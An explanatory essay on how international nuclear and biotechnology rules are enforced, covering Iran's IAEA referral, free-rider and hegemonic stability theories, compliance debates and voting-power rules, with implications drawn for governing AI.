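# Great-power leadership and deciding votes in the enforcement of nuclear and biotechnology rules, and what they imply for AI

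## What it takes to enforce an international rule on technology

International rules on nuclear energy and biotechnology limit what governments, companies and laboratories may do with technologies that can help people or kill them in large numbers. Governments have negotiated such rules since the 1950s and have set up international bodies to run some of them. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants around the world. Political scientists use the word "regime" for the rules, bodies and habits by which states jointly govern a subject. Most of these bodies have modest budgets and cannot force states to comply. When a state that has broken a rule returns to compliance, it is usually because a few strong states supplied the money, intelligence and economic pressure to make that happen.

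Some writers conclude from that record that a regime for a dangerous technology needs great powers to lead it and someone with authority to decide when its members disagree. People have applied this conclusion to artificial intelligence since 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate. The nuclear record does look good. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that only ten have ever acquired them, and that South Africa dismantled its arsenal. It is much harder to say how much of this restraint the great powers produced.

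### Four tasks

Part of the difficulty is that "enforcing a rule" covers four jobs. States have to make the rule, and someone has to verify whether each state keeps it. If a state breaks the rule, a body with the authority to do so has to declare a breach. The fourth job is enforcement in the narrow sense, which means penalizing breaches or rewarding compliance so that states keep the rule. An international body can take on the first three jobs and still depend on governments for the fourth, as Iran's recent history illustrates.

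Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors found uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared and spent years asking where they came from. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Reporting that breach to the UN Security Council took a separate resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The remaining member did not vote because it was behind on its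 dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

By then the Agency had nearly exhausted its powers. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of supplied materials, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's privileges by a two-thirds vote. These measures have little effect on a state that can do without the Agency's help. Sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where Russia and China can each block a decision with a veto. Both had joined Iran in condemning the resolution, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rated action by the Council as unlikely. The Council met on 27 October, and the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, but NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief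 Urges Iran To Grant Access* described the referral as largely symbolic. A month later Iran's nuclear chief was still rejecting the demand for inspections.

The same procedure had led to sanctions twenty years earlier. After the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused. The Agency had the same legal powers in 2006 and 2026, but the Council's permanent members were willing to act together only in 2006.

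Israel and the United States did not wait for the Council before bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Bombing counts as enforcement because it penalizes a breach, but here it also weakened verification. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since, and they cannot account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iranian officials now argue that the strikes have made safe inspection impossible.

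### Why power stations and bombs share a regime

The same machines can make fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share by removing other atoms. According to the Arms Control Association, most power reactors need 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, research reactors up to about 20 percent, and weapons 90 percent or more.

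A state that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Starting from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 825 to reach the 4 percent used in reactor fuel, another 140 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, which changes the figures slightly but not the conclusion.) Iran's missing stock was enriched to 60 percent, which on the same count leaves only about four more atoms to remove before it reaches weapons grade. Grossi has warned that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs.

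Plutonium is a second route. A running reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can then separate from the spent fuel in a step called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can go back into a reactor or into a weapon.

One regime therefore has to cover both peaceful and military uses, and its founders could not simply outlaw the equipment. The NPT forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation observes that getting a country to give up these activities takes some mixture of threats, sanctions and diplomacy. The treaty also leaves room for dispute about where peaceful use ends. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) sets out the position of the United States, Britain, France and Germany that Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy depends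 on its full compliance with the treaty. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have centred on opposing views of where the line runs. Declaring a breach is thus partly a political act, which is one reason voting rules matter.

The nuclear regime has five main parts:

- The IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects it.
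- The NPT, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, contains the central promise not to spread or acquire the weapons.
- Supplier controls are export rules that the main sellers of nuclear goods coordinate, chiefly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from 1974. They rest on supplier leverage, the power to make others comply by withholding fuel, equipment or market access.
- The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force.
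- The safety conventions, above all the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, deal with accidents; governments review one another's reports, and a bad report carries no penalty.

### Biotechnology has several regimes

Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. Genetic engineering needs no rare material comparable to enriched uranium, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have the equipment, so governments have dealt separately with each thing they feared: laboratory accidents, modified crops in the fields, trade barriers, and weapons.

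National regulators and funders do most of the everyday enforcement. A regulator can keep a modified crop off the market, and a funder can stop paying a laboratory that ignores its safety rules, so a single government may perform all four tasks within its own country. Between countries, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 lets a state assess living modified organisms, such as seeds, and refuse them before the first shipment arrives for release into its environment. But a member of the World Trade Organization can challenge an import ban that lacks scientific support, and if it wins and the ban stays, it can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. States therefore face the strongest international penalty in this field for restricting biotechnology too much, whereas the nuclear regime punishes them for restricting themselves too little.

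The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the convention has 187 member states, a support staff of three and no inspectors. Its members have completed the first of the four tasks and left the other three mostly to one another's intelligence services.

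### Two theses

The claim that such regimes need great powers and a decider runs together two ideas that can be true or false separately.

The leadership thesis holds that some state or small group must bear a large share of the burden of enforcement, because otherwise nobody will. Inspectors need salaries, intelligence agencies need satellites, sanctions lose exporters their customers, and the use of force kills people. A leading state is one both able and willing to bear such a share. It need not be a great power, meaning a state so strong that others cannot force it to comply without suffering more than they would accept. A rich country of middling strength could pay for an inspectorate, and a great power can refuse to pay for anything. When a leading state is also a great power, as the United States has often been in nuclear affairs, the regime relies on a state that it cannot discipline.

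The tie-breaking thesis holds that when members disagree, someone must have the right to settle the matter. A casting vote, an extra vote that a chair uses only when the others are equally divided, would seldom help because exact ties are rare. The Security Council's difficulty over Iran is the veto, which a casting vote would not override. In bodies that decide by consensus, a measure passes only if no member objects, so one member can block it much as a veto does. Russia, for example, has held up changes to the export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. To guard against such deadlock, founders can require a supermajority, such as two thirds, instead of unanimity, or use weighted votes, which count for more according to a member's money, size or capability. They can also write a default rule, which fixes what happens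 if the members decide nothing.

Iran is an unusually clear example of a default rule. The 2015 nuclear deal had suspended the UN's sanctions, and under its "snapback" clause a complaint would bring them back unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Russia and China could block a new resolution but not the return of the old ones. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the clause in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records four votes for a draft to prolong the relief, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

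The Council never approved the experts who were to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate that 11 of the 15 members supported. According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), one option now is for the United States, Britain, France and Germany to do the monitoring themselves, an arrangement with a precedent in North Korea. So a default rule settled the legal question, but applying the sanctions was left to whichever states would take on the work.

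### Who holds these views, and who doubts them

The political scientist Daniel Drezner comes close to the leadership thesis when he argues that global regulation works if the great powers act together and mostly fails if they do not. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* urges Washington to lead on AI as it once led on nuclear energy, but it also argues that American leadership and the IAEA each needed the other. It adds that the Agency earned its standing partly by staying independent enough to contradict the United States over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003. Wasil and colleagues raise the idea of giving the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra voting power.

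Defenders of equal voting appeal to the sovereign equality of states, a principle in the IAEA's own Statute, and object to any rule that lets strong states decide for the rest. Writers on legitimacy are more concerned with whether a regime with such a rule would last. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, for instance, have argued that global institutions need support that rests on more than fear and self-interest. Some critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology strongly favor great-power leadership. They credit American efforts to contain nuclear technology, more than any cooperative institution, with keeping the danger down.

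### What would count as evidence

The claim that great-power leadership matters for enforcement has three versions. Leadership may be necessary, meaning that no rule is enforced without it; sufficient, meaning that rules are enforced wherever it exists; or merely helpful, meaning that it makes enforcement more likely. The claim about deciding votes has the same three versions, and different evidence would count against each.

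| Version | Evidence against the leadership thesis | Evidence against the tie-breaking thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Many states share the cost thinly, and a reluctant state still complies | Members split, nobody can settle the matter, and a reluctant state still complies |
| Sufficient | A leading state pays heavily, and the breach continues | Someone settles the split in favour of acting, and the breach continues |
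| Helpful | Regimes with a leading state do no better than similar regimes without one | Divided bodies with a tie-breaker act no more often, and no more effectively, than similar bodies without one |

Iran's case counts against both the claim that great-power leadership is enough to enforce a rule and the claim that a deciding vote is enough. The United States has drafted resolutions, imposed its own sanctions and gone to war, but inspectors are still shut out. The snapback clause settled a split in the Security Council in favour of sanctions, but the standoff continued. Supporters of great-power concert can fairly reply that there was no concert, because two other great powers opposed the United States. But that changes their thesis from "someone must lead" to "the strongest states must agree", which is a much more demanding condition.

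Claims that something is necessary for enforcement can sometimes be protected too easily from contrary evidence. If "leader" means whichever state did the enforcing, every success has a leader by definition, so a test has to identify the state and its share of the burden before looking at the result. The claim that enforcement requires a tie-breaker has a similar problem. Every voting rule has a default, since a failed motion leaves things as they were, and if that default counts as a tie-breaker, every voting body has one. The claim is informative only if "tie-breaker" means an arrangement that can produce action over a member's objection.

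Claims that great-power leadership helps enforcement are the most plausible and the hardest to test. Strong states choose which regimes to lead, and they may pick the easy ones or step in only when things are going badly. Either habit would distort a simple comparison of regimes with and without such leadership. When a regime has few violations, states may fear punishment, or they may never have wanted to break the rule. There are also few breaches to study. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the IAEA's history.

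## Why enforcement may need a strong state, in theory

With so few breaches on record, much of the case for great-power leadership rests on economic theory. When somebody stops a state from running a secret weapons plant, every country that feared the plant is safer, including those that did nothing to help. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one country's safety does not reduce another's. The costs fall only on the countries that give up trade or send aircraft, so each state would prefer that others carry out the punishment. Economists call this free riding. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a contribution may add a good deal to the total while bringing the contributor almost nothing back. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and the good is not provided.

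### A worked example

Suppose punishing a violator costs 12 units, counting both money and risk. One large state gains 15 from the punishment and nine small states gain 2 each, for a total of 33. The large state comes out 3 ahead even if it bears the full cost, so it has reason to act without a treaty or organisation. A small state acting alone would lose 10, and since the large state will act anyway, the small states contribute nothing.

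The economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 work underlies most of this literature, called a group with such a member "privileged". A group is privileged if one member's share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain. Here the large state's share is 15/33, or 45 percent, and the cost is 12/33 of the gain, or 36 percent. The large state therefore pays the whole cost for less than half of the benefit, which Olson described as exploitation of the great by the small. He also concluded that such a state provides too little enforcement. An extra round of inspections that cost 1 and brought the group 2 would be worth having, but the large state would decline to pay for it because its 45 percent share of the benefit is only 0.9.

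If the large state is split into two that gain 7.5 each, neither will pay 12 alone, but if they share the cost equally, each pays 6 and is 1.5 better off. Neither can free ride on the other, because if one drops out the other stops too. The bargaining can still fail, because any split in which each pays between 4.5 and 7.5 leaves both ahead, and each will press for the smaller share. Olson thought that intermediate groups like this one might or might not act, and would never act without some coordination. A referee with authority to set each state's share would help here, so the model supports the tie-breaking thesis, but only on who pays how much.

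Seven of the small states could also act together, contributing about 1.7 each and gaining 2 each. But the other two would also gain 2 each without contributing, so every small state would rather be one of those two. In large groups, where nobody notices whether one member has contributed, Olson expected no action unless a separate incentive rewarded contributors or penalised the rest.

This argument assumes that the large state is not the violator. If it is, it will not punish itself, and only the small states' combined gain of 18 is left to set against the cost of enforcement. That cost is unlikely to stay at 12 when the target can retaliate, and if it passes 18, the nine small states would lose more than they gain by enforcing the rule, even if they acted together. The large state's allies have much of the same protection. Enforcement leaves the large state only 3 ahead, so it will let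 an ally's breach pass if punishing it would cost more than 3 in lost bases, contracts or goodwill. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that the IAEA's monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. On its own terms, then, the leadership thesis predicts enforcement mainly against weak states without strong allies.

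### Hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory is roughly the claim that world order needs a hegemon, a state that dominates the others. It began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who was trying to explain the Great Depression. In a passage from 1973 quoted in *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012), he blamed the length and depth of the slump on "British inability and United States unwillingness" to take responsibility for the system. Britain, which had steadied the world economy before 1914, could no longer afford to, and the United States could but did not yet see why it should. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", a line that Cohen (2008) uses in *A Really Big Question* to introduce the debate.

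Kindleberger's account is evidence against one version of the leadership thesis, since the world's strongest economy was present throughout the 1930s and did not lead. He was also less dogmatic than some of his successors. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger 1988) gives two possible reasons why the victors managed the world economy better after 1945 than after 1918: America led, and economists had learned something in between.

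The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, turned the idea into a general claim about power, arguing that free trade needs a hegemon both to start and to continue. He compared this argument with six historical periods. The broad pattern fitted, but the timing did not. Britain kept to open trade long after its dominance had faded, and the United States adopted it well after becoming the leading economy. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, weakened the claim from "necessary" to "helpful", in the terms set out earlier, by saying that openness is "most likely" when one state dominates.

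*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) distinguishes two versions of the theory: a benevolent one, in which the leader pays and everyone else benefits, and a coercive one, in which the leader makes the others contribute. The large state in the example could charge each small state 1, collect 9, and pay only 3 itself, and the small states would still be better off than with no enforcement. If it charged them 2.5 each, they would be worse off. Whether smaller countries should welcome a hegemon depends on which of these outcomes they get, and the model does not determine that.

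Snidal's more damaging point is that both versions assume states cannot act collectively. Without that assumption, a hegemon's decline may just replace one state that gains 15 with two that each gain 7.5 and can share the burden. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive the decline, but thought Snidal had defended the point badly and built a different model to support it. Bailin (2000), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, proposed that several great powers could together do a hegemon's job, but that they would need an institution to hold them together as well as strength and worldwide interests. Without the institution, distrust and broken promises would return within the group.

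Others denied that open trade, the theory's usual example, was a public good, since a country can shut outsiders out of its market. Gowa replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics had overstated their case. Whoever is right about trade, the objection is weaker against nuclear enforcement, because nobody can limit the benefits of stopping a bomb programme to the countries that contributed.

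### Agreements without a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes it easier to create a regime, but denied that the regime must collapse when that state declines. He had laid the groundwork in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), where he argued that self-interested states want common rules because regimes make agreements easier to reach and supply information about who is keeping them. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai traces much of this school of thought to one model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. If they meet repeatedly and can see who cheated, fear of retaliation or a bad reputation may keep them honest.

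If the nine small states have no large one to help them and all pay, each contributes about 1.3 per case for a net gain of about 0.7. A state that skips a payment saves 1.3, but if the others notice and never pay again, it loses 0.7 on each later case and is worse off by the third. An inspectorate that reported who had paid would let the states threaten to stop paying if one of them skipped, even without a hegemon.

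The threat is weak because once one state has dropped out, the other eight can split the bill at 1.5 each and still gain, so they have good reason to carry on and let the defector free-ride. Kindleberger (1986) reviewed Keohane's book under the title *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*, which hints at a related concern that cooperation that outlives its leader may continue only through inertia.

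*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty, so its members must want to stay in. One of the paper's models also rules out empty threats, meaning punishments that members would rather negotiate away than carry out. When many countries share a resource, treaties that meet these conditions do little better than no treaty.

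The seven small states that share the cost of enforcement meet a simple version of this standard. If one leaves, the other six gain 12 from enforcement, exactly what it costs them, so they may as well stop, and the state that left loses its own gain of 0.3. If eight or nine contribute, one can leave without ending enforcement, so the membership shrinks to seven. If enforcement costs 17 instead, all nine have to contribute and none gains by leaving, so participation is complete, but the group has little to gain and ends up only 1 better off.

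Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves something similar for a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, three may be too many or 200 may be few enough. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a small-group success. When a great many countries are involved, full cooperation lasts only if the total gain is modest. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists use "self-enforcing" to predict how many states will join an agreement. Making members keep their promises is a separate task that also has to be paid for.

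Nearly every state belongs to the NPT. Barrett's reasoning gives us reason to suspect that most of them gave up very little by joining.

### Do most states need punishing?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think it more useful to assume that states tend to comply than to assume, as all these models do, that states break rules whenever they benefit from doing so. Officials cannot constantly recalculate whether a rule serves their interests, so they follow it. Governments have usually negotiated a treaty to suit them before they sign it, and they feel some obligation to do what they signed.

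When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, weak administration or the time that big changes take. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, and may not manage it. Sanctions would not improve its administrative capacity, and Chayes and Chayes also regard them as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They prefer technical help, more openness and procedures for settling what the rule means. They admit that no statistic could prove the assumption behind this view, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

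Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this proves little. They imagine a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that cannot rehearse will choose easier music, and states likewise choose treaties they can easily keep. The important measure is a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes, in a footnote, give the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

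Downs and colleagues then model the link between depth and punishment. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. If one state cheats, the other can retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a while. A 5 percent cut holds if the retaliation lasts two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5 percent, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

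The historical evidence is suggestive rather than decisive. SALT II, a 1979 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons. Trade rules, by contrast, became much stricter, and so did the penalties for breaking them. Under the old trade agreement, the accused state could block a ruling against it, whereas the World Trade Organization adopts a ruling unless every member objects.

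The best evidence for enforcement comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 a treaty limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, and they exceeded the limit many times over. Governments then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. But this is rather poor evidence that enforcement needs a hegemon, because detaining a ship is cheap for the port and many ports can do it without waiting for a leader. Downs and colleagues themselves suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised.

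They also concede that the nuclear arms treaties around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for punishment, though the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time and might have cut its arsenal anyway. They think new technology, shifting prices and changing ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. And they say their argument "fizzles" if important rules seldom tempt states to cheat.

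For nuclear weapons, both camps may be right about different countries. The NPT is very deep for a government that wants a bomb but shallow for a state that never wanted one. Such a state complies without any threats and needs the IAEA's help with its bookkeeping. Compliance can therefore be excellent on average even if nobody can resolve a handful of cases without heavy pressure, and those are the cases where one would want a leading state.

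### Drezner's concert of great powers

Daniel Drezner's theory requires powerful states but not a single leader. Writing in Cato Unbound (2007) about his book *All Politics Is Global*, he called agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". His subject was economic regulation, and he measured power by market size, so he counted only two great powers, the United States and the European Union. Companies everywhere want to sell in both markets, so a rule that both adopt tends to become the global rule.

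Whether they agree depends on what Drezner calls adjustment costs, the costs of changing regulations that domestic firms and voters are attached to. In the example with two large states, the pair gain 15 together and pay 12, which leaves 3. If their combined adjustment costs exceed 3, no way of splitting the 12 can satisfy both.

When the great powers agree, Drezner expects effective rules even if others object. After the financial crises of the 1990s, developing countries faced high costs from strict banking standards, so the United States and the EU set the standards in a smaller club, the Financial Stability Forum. When the great powers disagree, he expects rival standards, with each side recruiting followers, as happened with genetically modified crops. The result can also be a "sham standard", which the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, responding to Drezner in Cato Unbound's *Globalization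 and Global Governance* (2007), describes as a rule too loose to have any real effect.

This is a problem for the tie-breaking thesis. Drezner grants that weaker states can block decisions in bodies where everyone has a seat, but he thinks this gains them little, because the great powers move the decision to another body. When the UN's telecommunications agency looked like an obstacle, they had a new private body run the Internet's address system. Weighted votes also didn't make it easy for the United States and the EU to get their way in the international financial institutions, which had a strong habit of deciding by consensus. If Drezner is right, great powers don't need a deciding vote when they agree and won't let one bind them when they disagree.

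Four case studies are thin support for Drezner's claim of "necessary and sufficient", and he admits that one of them fits badly. In 2001 campaigners for cheap medicines won a public health exception to the world's patent rules, which the great powers had resisted. He replies that the United States and the EU later reversed much of that gain, partly through bilateral trade deals. Perhaps so, but the thesis is hard to refute if any defeat for the great powers can be treated as temporary. It is also harder to apply to weapons, because the promise of access to a large market has much less influence on a government that would accept poverty to get a bomb than on a company that wants to sell there.

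### What the models can establish

In the public-goods model, a state does better by acting than by letting a breach stand if it gains more from enforcement than the whole cost, knows this, and has no private reason to spare the violator. But Olson noticed that when more than one state is in that position, each may hold back in the hope that another will act. He doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever, but with a nuclear programme under way, they may not have long to correct it.

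The model cannot show that a leader is necessary. If enforcement is worthwhile for one large state, it can also be worthwhile for two medium-sized states or seven small ones acting together. To rule out these groups, one must assume that the two would fail to agree on how to divide the burden, that the seven could not organise, and that states act only on their own gains, although people in laboratory experiments often pay to punish free riders at a loss to themselves. These assumptions are empirical and may hold for some kinds of enforcement but not others. For example, few states could bomb an enrichment plant, but a medium-sized industrial country can refuse to sell it pumps.

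## How voting rules share out power

States that enforce a rule together have to decide in each case whether to act and how to divide the cost. When they disagree, the outcome depends on their voting rule. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the legal scholars Posner and Sykes found a "bewildering variety" of such rules in use and thought all the major ones unsatisfactory in some way. The table compares the main types. Most of its examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough.

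| Rule | What it takes to act | When members split | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal majority | More than half the votes, one per member | The larger side wins | UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions |
| Supermajority | A larger share, such as two thirds | A minority of more than one third can block | IAEA Board, on the budget |
| Weighted voting | A fixed share of unequal votes | The result depends on who is on each side | International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
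| Veto | The required votes, with no veto-holder against | One veto-holder can block | UN Security Council |
| Consensus | No member objects | Any member can block | World Trade Organization (WTO), in most matters |
| Casting vote | Half the votes plus the chair's extra vote | The chair settles an exact tie | International Court of Justice |
| Default rule | Nothing, unless members vote to stop it | The default stands | WTO rulings on trade disputes |

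### The price of a stricter rule

Posner and Sykes explain the choice among these rules as a trade-off. A stricter rule raises decision costs, because more states have to agree before anything happens, but it lowers exploitation costs, the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes. Economists have made the same argument about constitutions since the 1960s. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* says that a dictator faces almost no decision costs but is likely to harm many others, while a unanimous decision harms nobody but takes the most bargaining.

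To get an idea of how steep the trade-off is, suppose that 15 members each have one vote and toss a coin to decide how to cast it on every motion.

| Votes needed out of 15 | Motions that pass | Chance that a motion passes when a given member opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 40% |
| 9 | 30% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 9% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0 |

A two-thirds rule makes a member much less likely to lose a vote it cares about, but if each member is equally likely to vote for or against a motion, the body passes less than a third of what it would pass by simple majority. Governments don't vote at random, and a group with similar interests will pass far more. If each member supports a motion with a probability of 80 percent, a simple majority passes nearly everything, though a unanimity rule still blocks more than 96 percent of motions. Posner and Sykes therefore expect similar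 states to choose less strict rules than a mixed group would.

This all assumes that the losing side obeys. A vote of 10 to 5 for sanctions will have little effect if the five are the target's main trading partners and keep trading with it. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli modelled bodies whose members comply only when it suits them. They found that unanimity was the best rule under a wide range of conditions, which may be why so many bodies use it.

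### Why strong and weak states want different rules

A strong state that joins a body with equal votes may have to spend resources on decisions it opposed. In the earlier example of one large state and nine small ones, the nine could vote to make the large state spend 12 units punishing a violator, even when it gains only 5. The large state would do better to stay outside, or to join only if the votes do not bind it.

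The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted votes, though American critics also objected to sharing mining royalties. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. They also accepted equal votes in GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, because it was mainly a place to negotiate and they could easily leave. A state that has already joined an organisation can threaten to withhold its money. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American contribution to the UN by a fifth unless the organisation adopted weighted voting on its budget (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000, *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*).

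Weak states have the opposite fear. O'Neill and Peleg point out that if votes followed size or wealth, a few large states could impose their wishes on the rest. India, for example, has about 50,000 citizens for every one in Palau. To protect weak states, some bodies give every member an equal number of "basic votes" and divide the rest by size. At the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, basic votes made up about 11 percent of all votes in 1946. Inflation and economic growth had reduced that share to about 2 percent by 2000, and it is now about 5 percent.

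Basic votes can even reduce a small member's influence. Suppose five members have 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, and 51 votes win. The smallest member can win by joining the largest, for a total of 52. If a quarter of the votes become basic votes, the members have 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest member now has more votes but no influence, because it and the largest member total only 49, and the three middle members can win without it. O'Neill and Peleg, who constructed the example, think such a result is unlikely in a large body.

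O'Neill and Peleg favor counting each vote twice, once with all members equal and once by weight, and requiring a majority of both. The idea comes from a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia, where 40 of 45 members wanted to appoint one man as synagogue caretaker, but the other five paid 60 percent of the tithes. The rabbi upheld the custom that a candidate needed a majority of both people and money. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, uses a stricter version that requires 60 percent of the countries and 60 percent of the contributions. A double majority lets the rich members and the poor members each block a motion as a group. O'Neill and Peleg calculate, partly from UN roll calls, that a double majority with both thresholds at one half would pass only slightly fewer motions than a simple majority.

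The Seabed Authority's Council has separate chambers for groups such as mining investors, mineral exporters and developing countries. Bräuninger (2003) argues that chambers are more likely to be effective than a single majority vote if each consists of a key group with a distinct interest. Weak states can also ask for the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by weighted or majority vote than in those that decide unanimously. They regard the clauses as insurance for weak members. In an enforcement body, however, violators can also use them to leave.

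### What a vote is worth

A member's number of votes is a poor guide to its influence. In a committee of three whose members have 1, 3 and 3 votes and need 4 to win, any two can win together, so the member with 1 vote is as powerful as the others. If they need 5, that member can never affect the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, recalls that Luxembourg had no influence for this reason from 1958 to 1972 in what is now the Council of the European Union. It had 1 vote, the other five members had 4 or 2 each, and a decision needed 12. The other members' votes for a proposal always added up to an even number, so they came to either at least 12 or at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote could not change the result.

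In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed a way to measure each committee member's voting power. In their model, members join a coalition in favour of a motion one by one, and the member who turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one is the pivot. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of joining in which that member is the pivot.

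With two equal states and majority rule, a motion needs both votes, so either state can block it. Whichever state joins second is the pivot, so each has an index of 50 percent. If one state receives a casting vote, its index rises to 100 percent, because it can pass or defeat any motion alone. Two rivals of similar strength are therefore unlikely to agree on which of them should have the casting vote.

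With three equal states, any two can pass a decision. Each state casts the deciding second vote in two of the six possible orders, so its index is one third. When two states disagree, the third decides, which gives the group a tie-breaker without granting any state a special right.

A state with 52 of 100 votes decides everything by simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule it needs 15 more votes to act. The other members hold only 48 and can do nothing without it, so it keeps a veto but can no longer act alone. If 48 states hold those votes, one each, the large state's index falls from 100 to 69 percent. (One proposal for an international AI project would give the United States 52 percent.)

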